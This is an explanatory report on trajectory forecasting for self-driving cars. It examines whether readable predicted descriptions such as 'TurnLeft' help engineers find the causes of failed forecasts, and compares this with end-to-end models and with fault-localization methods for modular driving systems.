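# Can a readable predicted description show why a trajectory forecast failed? Inspectable descriptions compared with end-to-end models

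## What is a trajectory forecast, and where can a readable description sit in it?

Trajectory forecasting means predicting where a road user, such as a car, cyclist or pedestrian, will be over the next few seconds. Self-driving vehicles need these predictions to choose their own paths. Most forecasting models take in numbers and return numbers, but some also output a short description of the predicted future, such as "turn left" or "slow down", before or alongside the path. One reason the researchers who build these models give for including the description is that when a forecast is wrong, an engineer can read the description, see what went wrong and decide which training data to collect. Judging that claim requires knowing what a forecast consists of, how people score it, and how the words connect to the path.

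### Inputs, outputs and several futures

*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes the usual form of the task. The model receives a map of the fixed scene (lanes, crosswalks) and the recent history of the relevant road users. For each road user, it returns K possible future trajectories, typically six, each with a confidence score. A trajectory here is a list of positions at fixed time intervals. *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as learning a probability p(Y | X, I), where Y is the future positions, X is the observed states of the road users and I is context such as the map.

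*Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) includes 250,000 recorded traffic scenes of eleven seconds each. The model receives the first five seconds and has to predict the other six. At ten positions per second, that means fifty positions in and sixty out. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, where the model has to predict eight seconds from about one second of past motion. In both datasets, a perception system has already turned the sensor data into tracks, so a forecaster that uses only the tracks has no information about details such as a driver's turned head.

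The model returns several trajectories because the past does not determine the future. A car approaching an intersection may go straight or turn, and its motion until then can be the same in both cases. A model that can return only one trajectory, and is penalized for its distance from the actual one, may well predict a path between the two, which no driver would take.

Training such a model needs no human labelling of the answers, because the recording already contains what each road user did next. But the recording doesn't include reference descriptions, so somebody has to write them, or write rules that compute them from the recorded trajectory.

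### Scoring a forecast

Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance in metres between the predicted and the actual position, averaged over all time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last time step only. Suppose that a car crosses an intersection at a steady 5 metres per second. With x pointing forward and y to the left, it reaches (5, 0), (10, 0) and (15, 0) after one, two and three seconds. A model has returned these three forecasts:

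| Forecast | Predicted positions | Distance from actual position | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins a left turn | (5, 1), (10, 4), (15, 8) | 1, 4, 8 m | 4.33 m | 8 m |
| Brakes in its lane | (4, 0), (6, 0), (7, 0) | 1, 4, 8 m | 4.33 m | 8 m |
| Carries on, a little slower | (5, 0), (9, 0), (13, 0) | 0, 1, 2 m | 1 m | 2 m |

Best-of-N error is the error of the closest of N forecasts. Here N is three, and the best-of-three errors are 1 metre (ADE) and 2 metres (FDE), whereas averages over all three forecasts would be about 3.2 and 6 metres. Papers usually call the best-of-N versions minADE and minFDE, but they differ in how they pick the "best" forecast. For example, *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) picks the forecast with the closest endpoint and reports that forecast's average error.

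Scoring this way is reasonable because the driver might have turned left, and a model should not lose points for listing that possibility. But the result depends heavily on N. On the Argoverse 2 leaderboard of December 2022, which Wilson and colleagues reproduce, the winning entry of that year's challenge had a final error of 4.61 metres with one trajectory and 1.36 metres with six. Almost any model will produce a trajectory close to the true one if it is given enough samples, so *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes the resulting low errors as deceptive. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) instead reports the average over twenty samples, because nobody can identify the best sample in advance.

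Even with N fixed at six, the score depends on how the six trajectories are chosen from the model's output. Knoche and colleagues took a single trained network and selected its six outputs by two different rules. On the Waymo test set, the rule that aimed at small distances gave a minFDE of 1.03 metres, and the rule that aimed at covering many distinct endpoints gave 1.33. The second rule did better on soft mAP, a Waymo score between 0 and 1 that rewards coverage, with 0.50 against 0.16 for the first. A difference in best-of-six error between two models may therefore reflect the selection rule as much as what the models have learned about traffic.

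A more basic problem for diagnosis is that different errors can produce the same scores. In the first two rows of the table, the left turn and the braking have the same ADE and the same FDE. From an FDE of 8 metres alone, an engineer cannot tell whether the model expected the wrong manoeuvre or the right one at the wrong speed, and so does not know whether to investigate turns or braking.

More detailed measurements recover some of the information lost in a single error number. *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* adds a lateral error, which compares the predicted and actual paths every 10 metres along the road instead of at equal times, so differences in speed don't affect it. If the spacing were short enough for the example, the braking forecast would have no lateral error, but the left-turn forecast would. The Waymo benchmark groups road users by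 the shape of the path they actually took, such as straight, left turn or stationary, and computes precision for each group before averaging. Neither method needs a model that outputs words. Anyone who plots the first forecast can also see that it goes left, so a predicted description is useful for diagnosis only if it adds information that the plot doesn't show.

### Two designs and three connections

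A model can map its input x directly to a trajectory y, or it can first produce a description d and then the trajectory. The second design can take quite different forms, depending on how the trajectory relates to the description.

- In a bottleneck, the model computes the trajectory from the description alone: d = g(x) and y = f(d). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) has a medical example, in which a network scores named findings on an X-ray, such as bone spurs, and grades the severity of arthritis from those scores and nothing else.
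- With a bypass, information from the input also reaches the trajectory by a route that avoids the description: y = f(d, x). The forecaster that Kuo, Huang and colleagues (2021) built in *Trajectory Prediction with Linguistic Representations* is of this kind, since the part that draws the path receives the predicted words together with a numerical encoding of past motion and map.
- As a parallel output, the description comes out of the same network as the trajectory but does not feed it: d = g(x) and y = f(x). *Concept Bottleneck Models* includes such a network for comparison, trained to predict the findings and the grade side by side; changing a finding by hand has no effect on the grade.

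All three designs can print "turn left" next to a path that bends left, so a reader could not tell them apart from the output alone. But how a wrong description relates to the forecast error depends on the design. In a bottleneck, the description was the trajectory stage's only input, while in a parallel design it may not have contributed to the error.

Text that comes before the trajectory can influence it, but the text is a bottleneck only if the later stage cannot access the original input. CoT-Drive, a forecaster in the survey by Xu and colleagues, writes out intermediate steps before it produces the trajectory, for example that a car is approaching a stop sign and will probably slow down. A language model that writes a sentence and then coordinates can ordinarily use both its input and the sentence to produce the coordinates, so information from the input can bypass the sentence.

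A "language-based" model does not necessarily produce readable output either. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies the term to models that represent coordinates as tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, and predict them one after another. The output of such a model may be a string of digits, which is no more informative to an engineer than any other list of positions.

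### Forecasting, planning and the word "end-to-end"

Forecasting predicts the path of another road user, while planning chooses the path of the system's own car. In a conventional self-driving system, forecasts are one of the planner's main inputs, so the two tasks are closely related and the literature often treats them as one. For example, the survey of forecasting by Xu and colleagues includes GPT-Driver, a language model that plans manoeuvres for its own car and writes out reasons for them.

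A description means something different in forecasting than in planning. "Turn left" is a guess when it describes another car, whose driver may do something else, but a decision when it describes one's own car, which can carry it out. A forecast that departs from the recorded path is wrong about what happened, even if it was a reasonable guess, whereas a plan that departs from what a human driver did may be just as safe. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that displacement from logged drives often fails to measure collision avoidance, progress along the route or recovery from the system's own mistakes. Much work on written reasoning comes from planning, particularly from driving vision-language-action models (driving VLAs), which take camera images, write text about the scene and output a path for their own car. Results from those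 models apply to forecasting only by analogy.

"End-to-end" also has two meanings, and confusing them makes the claim about diagnosis easy to misread. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands with a pipeline of separate modules for perception, planning and control. When the pipeline misbehaves, engineers can trace the fault to a module, such as a detector that missed an object. With the single network, they have few intermediate outputs to inspect, and finding the reason is difficult or even impossible. In this usage, a system is end-to-end if it has nothing readable between its input and its output.

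In the other sense, a system is end-to-end if engineers train all its parts together towards the final objective, whatever the parts output along the way. Guan and colleagues call the term overloaded and apply it to systems with a good deal of visible structure. Their example is UniAD, a driving system that keeps detection, tracking, mapping and the prediction of other road users as separate tasks and organises them around planning.

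A model can be trained end-to-end and still output a readable description. Kuo and colleagues, for example, train the network that generates their forecaster's words and trajectories end-to-end, but they also compare the forecaster with an end-to-end model, meaning one without a readable intermediate representation. Here, an end-to-end trajectory model is one that maps its inputs to a trajectory with no intermediate output meant for people, however it was trained.

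### The claim in two propositions

Kuo and colleagues make the claim about a forecast that went left when the car in fact kept its lane. The predicted description was "TurnLeft". From this word, they write, one can identify the cause of the error, and this can enable engineers to collect more targeted training examples; a model with nothing readable inside would not give "such clear guidance about what went awry and how to fix it". That is two propositions in one breath:

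1. When a trajectory forecast is wrong, the predicted description reveals the cause of the error.
2. The cause, once known, tells engineers which training data to collect.

A description can reveal why a forecast failed without leading engineers to useful training data, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the model predicted a left turn because its outdated map showed the lane ahead as closed. A description that mentioned the closed lane would reveal the cause, and the remedy would be a new map, not new training data. Or suppose engineers see "TurnLeft", gather many more recordings of cars going straight through intersections, and the error rate falls. The data may have helped for reasons unrelated to the word, and an engineer who had only looked at the plotted path might have collected the same recordings.

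Both propositions are also comparative. For them to hold, engineers with a description must be better at finding causes and choosing useful data than engineers with the same forecasts, the same recordings and an end-to-end trajectory model.

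## What did the 2021 model behind the claim do and show?

The claim and its "TurnLeft" example come from a paper that Kuo and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute and MIT released in 2021 and published at ICRA, a robotics conference, the following year. Their main aim was more accurate forecasts several seconds ahead, not diagnosis. They expected words to help because a single word such as "yield" sums up how two road users behave over an extended time. They saw a further advantage in engineers being able to read the words, which they supported mostly with examples.

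### From past motion to a sentence to a path

The model takes two seconds of observed traffic as input and forecasts the next three, for up to four road users in a scene. An encoder first compresses the observations of each road user into a short list of numbers. It combines the road user's position at each time step with the centrelines of the lanes and passes the sequence through an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a running state forward. Another network adds the relations between road users. The state at the last observed moment is the short list of numbers, called h0.

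A second LSTM then writes the description, one token at a time, from h0 and some random noise. Each token depends on h0 and on the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole description y₁, …, y_M satisfies

log p(y₁, …, y_M | past) = Σ log p(y_m | y₁, …, y_{m−1}, h0).

Different noise can give a different description, and each description leads to its own trajectory. In the main experiments, the model produces six pairs of descriptions and trajectories. Picking a word is an all-or-nothing step, which would normally stop a training signal from passing back through it. Kuo and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax, which lets errors in the trajectory also change which words the generator chooses.

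The trajectory decoder turns each token into a small vector and applies two kinds of attention, which are weighted averages whose weights the network learns. When a token refers to another road user, as in "Yield Agent#2", agent attention updates its vector with the current states of the road users in the scene, so the forecast can change if agent 2 speeds up. Token attention weights the words at each moment. For "SlowDown, TurnLeft", the decoder might put most of the weight on the first word at the start of the path and on the second word later. The decoder's LSTM takes the weighted mixture of words and the state of the road user being forecast, and outputs the next position.

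The decoder also receives h0, the bypass mentioned earlier, so when a wrong word appears with a wrong path, the word may not have caused the path error.

Two errors make up the training loss, with equal weight:

L = min over n of ADE(n) + (1/M) Σ cross-entropy(y_m, ŷ_m).

The first term is the best-of-N average error, so a mistaken left turn adds nothing to it if another sample comes closer to the recorded path. The second term applies only where a reference description exists, and penalizes the model for giving low probability to that description's tokens. A discriminator, a separate network trained to distinguish generated paths from recorded ones, pushes the forecasts towards realistic motion.

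One term of the loss compares the predicted path with the recorded path, and the other compares the predicted words with the reference words. Neither compares the predicted words with the predicted path, so the loss does not directly reward the model for keeping them consistent. The model may still learn to do so because consistency helps with both tasks.

### Rules that wrote the descriptions

No motion dataset came with descriptions, so Kuo and colleagues made their own for the first version of Argoverse. They wrote filters that compute tokens from a recorded trajectory:

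- Velocity, angular velocity and acceleration determine MoveFast, MoveSlow, Stop, TurnLeft, TurnRight, SpeedUp and SlowDown.
- The nearest lane centreline, and whether it changes, determines LaneKeep, LaneChangeLeft and LaneChangeRight.
- Intersections and overlaps between two paths determine Follow and Yield, each with the number of the other agent. For Yield, the road user must slow down and reach the shared area after the other one.

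These twelve words and the four possible agent numbers add up to the stated vocabulary size of 16. The filters ordered the tokens by time. When several tokens applied at once, the researchers kept one at random to imitate people, who mention only some of what they see. They excluded trajectories that were too short, agents that did not move, and cases where the tokens flipped between opposite meanings. This left 1,168,963 of 7,753,060 trajectories (15%) with descriptions, which averaged 3.17 tokens. About 273,000 of the descriptions mention another road user.

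For the other 85% of trajectories, only the trajectory part of the training shapes the words. The researchers rebalanced the described and undescribed examples in every epoch, so the language signal was stronger than the 15% suggests. They also expected the shared network to apply the meanings it learned from described road users to the rest, but they had no reference words to check this against.

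Because of how the filters work, a predicted description can differ from the reference without being wrong. A car that brakes while turning left may have only SlowDown as its reference description, because the random choice dropped the turn. A car that follows its lane round a left-hand bend can satisfy both LaneKeep, which depends on which lane the car is in, and TurnLeft, which depends on how fast it rotates. In one of Kuo and colleagues' examples, the reference is MoveSlow and the prediction also includes LaneKeep, and they treat LaneKeep as a word that the filters left out.

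The vocabulary also has no words for most reasons, such as a red light, a blocked lane or a missing stretch of map. Only Follow and Yield come close to explaining a movement. "TurnLeft", for example, names the predicted manoeuvre but not the feature of the scene that led to the prediction. Because the filters need only positions and a map, an engineer could also run them on the predicted path of a model that outputs no words.

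### Accuracy and the influence of the words

Kuo and colleagues compared their model with two decoders that use no words and with two reduced versions of their own. All five share the same encoder design. The errors are best-of-six, in metres, at three seconds:

| Decoder | ADE | FDE | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM, no words | 0.69 | 1.46 | 2.66 |
| Attention to other road users, no words | 0.67 | 1.39 | 2.51 |
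| Words, neither kind of attention | 0.67 | 1.44 | 2.61 |
| Words, token attention only | 0.67 | 1.39 | 2.56 |
| Full model | 0.65 | 1.35 | 2.41 |

The full model is the most accurate. Its average error is 2 centimetres lower than that of the best model without words, and its final error is 4 centimetres lower, both improvements of about 3%. The researchers report one figure per model, with no spread over repeated training runs, so it is hard to know how much of this small difference would remain if the models were trained again.

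It is also unclear whether the meaning of the words produced the gain. With token attention alone, the version with words has the same errors as the better of the two wordless decoders. The improvement appears only when agent attention feeds in the states of other road users through the words. The published comparisons leave out a more informative test, which would keep the whole architecture but remove the reference descriptions from training, so that the model could use its sixteen tokens in any way that lowered the error. If that version were just as accurate, the gain would have come from the extra components rather than the meaning of the words.

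The researchers also give errors at one second, but the labels look transposed, because the final error (0.28 metres for the full model) is smaller than the average error (0.40 metres) and errors normally grow with time. Either way, the models differ by at most a centimetre at one second, which fits the researchers' view that the words matter more at longer horizons.

The model's recall was 85.7%, meaning that this share of the reference tokens also appeared in the predicted descriptions. The researchers chose recall because an extra predicted word may be correct even though the filters missed it. That is a fair reason, but a model that listed every word in the vocabulary would score 100%. An engineer looking at "TurnLeft" needs to know the precision, which is how often the car turns left when the model predicts it, and the paper does not report this. It also does not break recall down by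 token. Most reference tokens concern simple matters such as speed, so a model could score well overall and still be poor at turns. The 85.7% also covers good and bad forecasts together, although only the bad ones matter for diagnosis.

The entropy column measures how widely a model's sampled trajectories spread. Kuo and colleagues used the same measure to estimate how much the words influence the path. They computed the entropy with the generated descriptions and again with descriptions containing only filler tokens. The average difference, which they call the information gain, was 0.48 bits. One bit would halve the effective range of outcomes, so 0.48 bits narrows it by roughly 28%.

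They regard this as a significant influence for descriptions that often have only one or two tokens, and add that it may be an underestimate, because the description was not a bottleneck. It could also be an overestimate, because a description made only of filler may be an unusual input for the decoder, and that may cause some of the extra spread. The figure is good evidence that the words affect the decoder's output, but as an average over many forecasts, it does not show whether the word or h0 produced a particular wrong turn. Lower entropy also does not mean a more accurate forecast, because six samples that all make the same mistaken turn would have low entropy too.

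The most direct evidence comes from a substitution test, in which the researchers changed the predicted description from "turn left" to "turn right" while keeping the observed past fixed. The predicted path changed accordingly, which supports the claim, because a description that was only a label would have had no effect on the path. However, they show the edit for only one past trajectory and do not report how often, or how far, the path follows the new word. In a model with a bypass, the path could follow the edit when both turns are plausible but not when h0 strongly favours one of them.

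Finally, Kuo and colleagues tried ordinary English by having people write captions for 40,000 trajectories from the Waymo dataset. They trained a version of the model on these captions with few other changes. People used a much more varied vocabulary than the filters, for example "drive after" and "drive behind" for following. The trained model produced sentences such as "The agent halts on crosswalk" and "The agent slows down because light".

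The second sentence offers a reason, which the sixteen-token vocabulary could not have done. But the inputs the researchers describe are past positions and lane centrelines, not the colour of any traffic light. If those were all the inputs, the model must have inferred the light from the place and the motion. The sentence may be a good guess at why drivers slow down there without showing what the model used. For this version, the paper includes sample sentences but reports no displacement errors, recall or failures.

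### The failure and what the authors inferred from it

The failure appears in one panel of one figure, where the model predicts TurnLeft but the reference description is LaneKeep. According to the caption, the error in the trajectory "is reflected in the generated sentence". This is weaker than the claim in the main text, where Kuo and colleagues say that the word identifies the cause. A word can reflect an error simply because the same mistaken estimate in h0 produced both the word and the path.

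The paper also doesn't specify which training examples engineers should collect in response to a failure. Its introduction suggests that a readable model lets engineers discover that "a particular word is not well trained". On that reading, engineers might collect more left turns so that the model learns the word properly. But the model may instead predict left turns too readily at places like this one, in which case engineers would want more examples of cars that keep their lane. The pair "LaneKeep, TurnLeft" is compatible with both explanations, which call for nearly opposite training examples.

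The researchers do not report the other five samples for this scene, so it is unclear whether "TurnLeft" was a real failure. It was if all six samples turned left, but if the other five kept the lane, the model did well to list a left turn as a possibility.

Another panel of the same figure labels two paths with the tokens that received the most attention at each point. The researchers infer from these labels that agent 0 slowed down and agent 1 therefore had to attend to it. The labels could help an engineer find the part of a path to which a word belongs, but attention weights alone do not show what the path would have been without that word.

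### What remained untested

Kuo and colleagues did not collect new examples based on what a description revealed, or retrain a model on such examples, so their paper contains no evidence about the second half of the claim. They say only that the description "can enable" targeted collection.

The claim about end-to-end models is more assertive, but the researchers did not test whether their failures are harder to diagnose. Such a test would give engineers failed forecasts from both kinds of model and check which kind let them find the cause more often or more quickly. The two decoders without words in the table above would have been suitable for this, but the researchers compared them only on accuracy and entropy.

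The researchers also did not count failures by cause. They give only one example to support their claim that when there is a prediction error, "this is evident from the predicted description". They could have checked this without new recordings, because the filters had already produced reference descriptions for part of the validation set. With these, they could have compared how often the predicted description was wrong in failed and successful forecasts. If the rates were almost the same, the description would be a poor guide to failure. A forecast might well have a correct description and a large error if, for example, a car turned left as predicted but much faster than predicted.

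The paper's support for the diagnostic claim consists of one failure, one edited description, and averages that measure something else. This is common in papers whose main results concern accuracy.

### Later forecasters that write descriptions

Several later models generate more text than Kuo's does. In their survey, Xu and colleagues place the 2021 model among the early ones, note that its descriptions came from hand-written rules, and devote a separate section to models that explain their predictions. Only two of the five examples in that section, LC-LLM and CoT-Drive, write about the future of other road users. The others are a model that outputs intermediate waypoints instead of words, the planner GPT-Driver, and a model that forecasts traffic flow. Xu and colleagues conclude that ensuring the fidelity of explanations in general "remains a challenge".

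In *LC-LLM*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to predict lane changes on German motorways. Given a written summary of the traffic, the model outputs its reasoning, an intention (keep lane, change left or change right) and four future positions. The reasoning lists notable features, such as a slower truck ahead, and a potential behaviour, such as changing left to overtake.

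As in the 2021 model, rules produced the reference texts, and some of these rules depend on what the vehicle did next. For instance, they treat the vehicle being a truck as notable only if it then changed lanes to the right. The reference reasoning is therefore partly based on hindsight, and it does not use the drivers' actual reasons.

Peng and colleagues measured the quality of the model's reasoning. They manually compared it with the reference in 100 random test cases, deducting 10 points for each wrong, missing or added feature and 50 for a wrong behaviour. The model scored 97.2. If that is an average out of 100, at most five of the cases can have had the wrong behaviour. The description is therefore usually correct on this dataset. But a random sample from such an accurate model contains very few failures, and the researchers did not separately examine whether the reasoning helped to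 explain them.

Liao, Kong and colleagues (2025) used a longer chain of text in *CoT-Drive*. They prompted GPT-4 Turbo to describe traffic scenes in four steps: the background, the interactions, the risks, and the likely manoeuvres with a justification for them. They then trained a small language model to produce similar text quickly enough for use in a car. Another network converts the text to numbers and combines them with features of the recorded motion, so CoT-Drive also has a bypass around the text.

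Liao and colleagues evaluate the small model's text with BERT-Score, which here measures how closely its words match those of GPT-4 Turbo's answer in meaning. A high score means that the small model imitates GPT-4 Turbo well. If GPT-4 Turbo predicted a lane change that never happened, a small model that repeated the prediction would still score well, so the score cannot test whether the text shows why a forecast failed.

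*Can Language Beat Numerical Regression?*, by Bae, Lee and Jeon, treats pedestrian forecasting as question answering. When asked where a pedestrian will walk, its model, LMTraj, answers with a list of coordinates. During training it also learns to answer five other questions, including which direction the pedestrian will take, who belongs to the same group and who is at risk of a collision. The direction answer resembles Kuo's tokens, with five options from "move forward" to "stop". But the question about the path does not include that answer, so it is a parallel output.

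Training on the extra questions reduced the average error of the single most likely path from 0.55 to 0.48 metres. Bae and colleagues also show examples of the social reasoning next to the predicted paths, but they do not use a wrong answer to explain a wrong path. Accuracy improved considerably more than in the 2021 paper. This is not evidence that the answers can explain failed forecasts, because learning to name a direction can improve the network's internal features even if nobody reads the answer.

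*VisionTrap* is a useful contrast because it uses language only during training. Moon, Woo and colleagues generated descriptions of road users from camera images, for example that a pedestrian is carrying stacked items and will probably stay where he is. During training, they brought the network's internal features for each road user closer to the matching description. The text part is then removed, and the model returns only trajectories. An engineer examining a failed forecast from this model has the camera images, the map and the path, but no predicted description.

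## What does a wrong description tell you about the cause of an error?

When a predicted path wrongly bends left and the description beside it is "TurnLeft", the description may explain the error, but an earlier mistake may have produced both. Sometimes predicting a left turn was reasonable and the driver did something else.

### Four combinations of description and trajectory

An engineer first has to decide what counts as wrong. Here, a description is wrong if it disagrees with the reference description, and a trajectory is wrong if its final error exceeds a chosen limit, say 3 metres. Every forecast then belongs to one of four groups:

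| | Trajectory right | Trajectory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Description right | There is no failure to explain. | The model expected the right manoeuvre. The speed or timing may be wrong, or the decoder may not follow the words. |
| Description wrong | The decoder did not follow the word, or the word made little difference, or the reference description is incomplete. | The model probably expected the wrong manoeuvre. The word may have caused the path error, or both may have a common cause. |

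The value of a wrong description as evidence depends on how often descriptions are also wrong when the trajectory is good, a case engineers have little reason to check. Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts, and 100 have a wrong trajectory. The description is wrong in 60 of those 100 failures and in 90 of the 900 good forecasts. Wrong descriptions are then six times as common among failures (60% against 10%), so they are a useful warning sign. If the description were instead wrong in 540 of the 900 good forecasts, the rate would be 60% in both groups, and a wrong description would not help identify failures. An engineer who read only the failures would see the same 60 wrong descriptions in both cases, and might find them equally convincing.

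### Correcting the description and running the model again

A substitution test goes further than counting, because it changes the description and measures what happens to the path. Let E be the trajectory error under the predicted description, and E\* the error when the engineer replaces it with the reference description and keeps all else fixed. The share of the error that the correction removes is

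(E − E\*) / E.

The "all else" that must stay fixed includes random choices. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which studies failures of language-model agents, explains that rerunning a process from an early step also redraws every random choice after it, so even an irrelevant step appears to have an effect. If the forecaster samples, the engineer should reuse the same random draws and compare the same sample before and after the change, not the best of six each time.

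Here are three invented cases, in all of which the car kept its lane:

| Predicted description | Reference description | E | E\* | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnLeft | LaneKeep | 12 m | 1.5 m | 87.5% |
| TurnLeft | LaneKeep | 12 m | 11 m | about 8% |
| LaneKeep | LaneKeep | 12 m | 12 m | 0% |

If correcting the wrong word in the description reduces the error from 12 to 1.5 metres, the decoder can draw a good path when given the right word. The error therefore arose in the description or in an earlier step.

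Substituting the correct description does not change the forecast if the predicted description was already correct, so the engineer has to look for another cause, such as the predicted speed. The substitution also has no effect in a model that outputs the description in parallel with the forecast, however wrong the description is.

A fall from 12 to 11 metres has two possible explanations. The decoder may not be using the description and may be drawing the path from other information, which a bypass makes possible. Or the path may respond to "LaneKeep", but not in the way the word implies. To find out which, the engineer can substitute a deliberately wrong description, such as "TurnRight". If the path hardly moves, the decoder is not using the description in this scene. If the path moves a long way but not to the right, the decoder is using the description incorrectly.

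In this second test, the engineer should measure the distance between the two predicted paths as well as their errors, since paths that end 12 metres too far left and 12 metres too far right have the same final error. The wrong description should also name a manoeuvre that the road allows, because "TurnRight" may have no effect on a decoder's forecast where there is no road to the right, yet change it at a crossroads. Kuo and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they changed "turn left" to "turn right", but they did not report replacing "TurnLeft" with "LaneKeep" in the forecast that failed.

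The reference description comes from the recorded future, so substituting it gives the decoder part of the answer. Almost any forecaster would do better if given the direction the car went. Even a share of 87.5% therefore shows that the right word would have been enough for a good path, but not that the model should have predicted that word.

### The faulty stage and the root cause

Suppose that correcting the word does remove most of the error. The engineer now knows that the model expected a left turn and that this expectation spoiled the path, but not why the model expected it. Several quite different faults would produce the same word:

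- The map marks the lane as left-turn only, although the road markings have since changed.
- The tracker has placed the car too far left for several time steps, so it appears to be starting a turn.
- A lorry hides the roadworks that close the road on the left.
- The training data contain few cars that go straight on from a lane like this one.

Only the shortage of examples clearly calls for more training data. The other causes call for a new map, a better tracker, or perhaps another sensor position. The engineer can distinguish the causes by applying the same substitution one stage earlier, correcting the map or the track and checking whether the model still predicts "TurnLeft". If it does, scarce data becomes a more plausible cause, although a programming error would produce the same result.

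Engineers who diagnose faults in machines distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) defines a *fault* as a state in which part of the system does not meet its specified requirements, and an *error* as the usual evidence of a fault, such as incorrect output data. A *failure* is the event in which the system cannot do its job. In these terms, a mistaken "TurnLeft" is an error caused by an underlying fault.

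A bug in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, shows how far the cause of an error can lie from the wrong description. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car that should have overtaken a nearly stationary vehicle but stayed behind it. The prediction module had forecast that the vehicle would move in a way that might block the manoeuvre. A readable description of that forecast would have led engineers to the right module, but that module contains more than 29,000 lines of code. The cause was one condition in a filter that was supposed to keep the forecasts for nearby vehicles in their lanes. The filter also deleted valid, high-confidence candidates, and later steps then chose a wrong trajectory from what remained. The developers fixed the bug by changing the condition. Collecting recordings of stationary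 vehicles in response to the wrong forecast would have left the bug in place.

The fault can also lie in a different module from the one that made the wrong forecast. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) repeats the official account of a collision in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle detected her 5.2 seconds before the collision but kept changing its classification of her. These changes cleared the record of her past movement, so the system forecast her path incorrectly. A description such as "static" would have accurately reflected the system's forecast, but the error began in perception. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) identifies this as a general difficulty, since small failures early in the pipeline become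 visible only later.

### Replacing whole modules with ideal ones

Driving systems built from separate modules are the closest parallel to a forecaster with a readable description, because people can inspect the output each module passes on. The perception module detects objects for the prediction and planning modules, and the control module steers the car along the planned path. Researchers can run a substitution test on a whole module by repeating a simulated drive that ended in a crash, this time replacing the module's outputs with correct ones. If the car no longer crashes, they attribute the crash to that module.

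Wan and colleagues automated this for Apollo. Their tool starts from a drive that broke a rule, for example by ending in a collision, and works as follows:

1. It replaces every module except the planner with an ideal substitute. If the violation still occurs, it blames the planner.
2. Otherwise, it replaces perception, prediction, control and localization (the module that estimates the car's own position) one at a time. It blames the first module whose replacement prevents the violation.
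3. It then searches that module's outputs, halving the range each time, for the latest moment at which correct outputs from then on would still have prevented the violation.

The simulator can supply ideal perception and prediction because it has the true position of every object and the path each will take. It has no ideal planner to supply because the researchers know of no algorithm that guarantees the best plan in the time available. They therefore blame the planner when they have ruled out the other modules, and report its first output that breaks a driving rule.

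The tool identified the right module for all eight real bugs in the test set and for every fault the researchers injected. It also found the right individual output in every case except one injected control fault. Each analysis took less than 21 minutes, while an experienced member of the team often needed half a day or more to understand a single drive.

However, the evidence about forecasting is weaker than it appears from these scores. Seven of the eight real bugs were in the planner and the other was in perception, so the results for prediction come entirely from injected faults, such as a missing predicted trajectory. The researchers also assume that only one module is at fault.

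That assumption often fails in a weaker driving system. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two existing test generators on Pylot, an open-source research system. The generators produced 363 collisions, but only 126 met the criterion of errors in exactly one module. In most of the others, several modules had made errors shortly before the crash.

Wang and colleagues also found that many errors are harmless. When they added random errors of up to half a metre to the predicted trajectories in successful drives, about 17% of those drives failed. A wrong intermediate output that precedes a crash may therefore not have caused it.

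The researchers assigned each collision in their own set to a single module, then checked the assignments by replacing that module's output with an ideal one. Using true future paths prevented 89.3% of the collisions assigned to prediction, and using correct object positions prevented 89.2% of those assigned to perception. The figure for planning and control was 100%, but the "ideal" output there was immediate braking, which can prevent a collision whatever caused it. The 100% result is therefore weak evidence that the planner or controller caused those collisions.

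They judge the forecaster on the input it received. If perception places a car half a metre too far left, they shift the true future path by the same amount before scoring the forecast. It would be useful to treat descriptions the same way, by asking whether "TurnLeft" was a reasonable description of the data that reached the model, faulty or not.

### Blaming the first unusable output

Replacing outputs requires a simulator or a model that engineers can run again. On a physical robot, it is easier to record what each stage produced and look for where the error began. Fu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *NovaPlan*, did this for a robot arm that plans by generating short videos of a task and copying the motion in them. They assigned each failed action to the first stage whose output the next stage could not reliably use. If a distorted depth estimate leads the object tracker to produce a useless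 path, they attribute the failure to depth estimation, not tracking.

In ten trials on each of three tasks, 3D object tracking had the highest failure rate (20.0%), followed by depth estimation (12.9%), hand calibration (6.7%) and grasping (5.9%). The stages that choose a video and check the result each failed 1.2% of the time, and video generation never failed. The problems are mainly in measuring geometry rather than planning, which gives the developers a clear priority.

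The rates also depend on the definition of failure. Video generation counts as failed only if none of the sampled videos is usable, because a later stage discards the bad ones. On a harder assembly task, only 33 of 104 individual videos were physically feasible. A generator can therefore have a failure rate of zero and still make frequent mistakes.

A bigger problem is that an unusable output can be hard to recognize. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) constructs perception outputs that score very highly on standard quality measures but still make a planner break driving rules. *SETA* (2026), a method for assigning faults in systems made of several AI components, starts from the same concern that a subtle early error can pass every check, because the checks are incomplete, and cause a visible failure at a later stage. A rule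 that blames the first detectable error would then blame the wrong stage.

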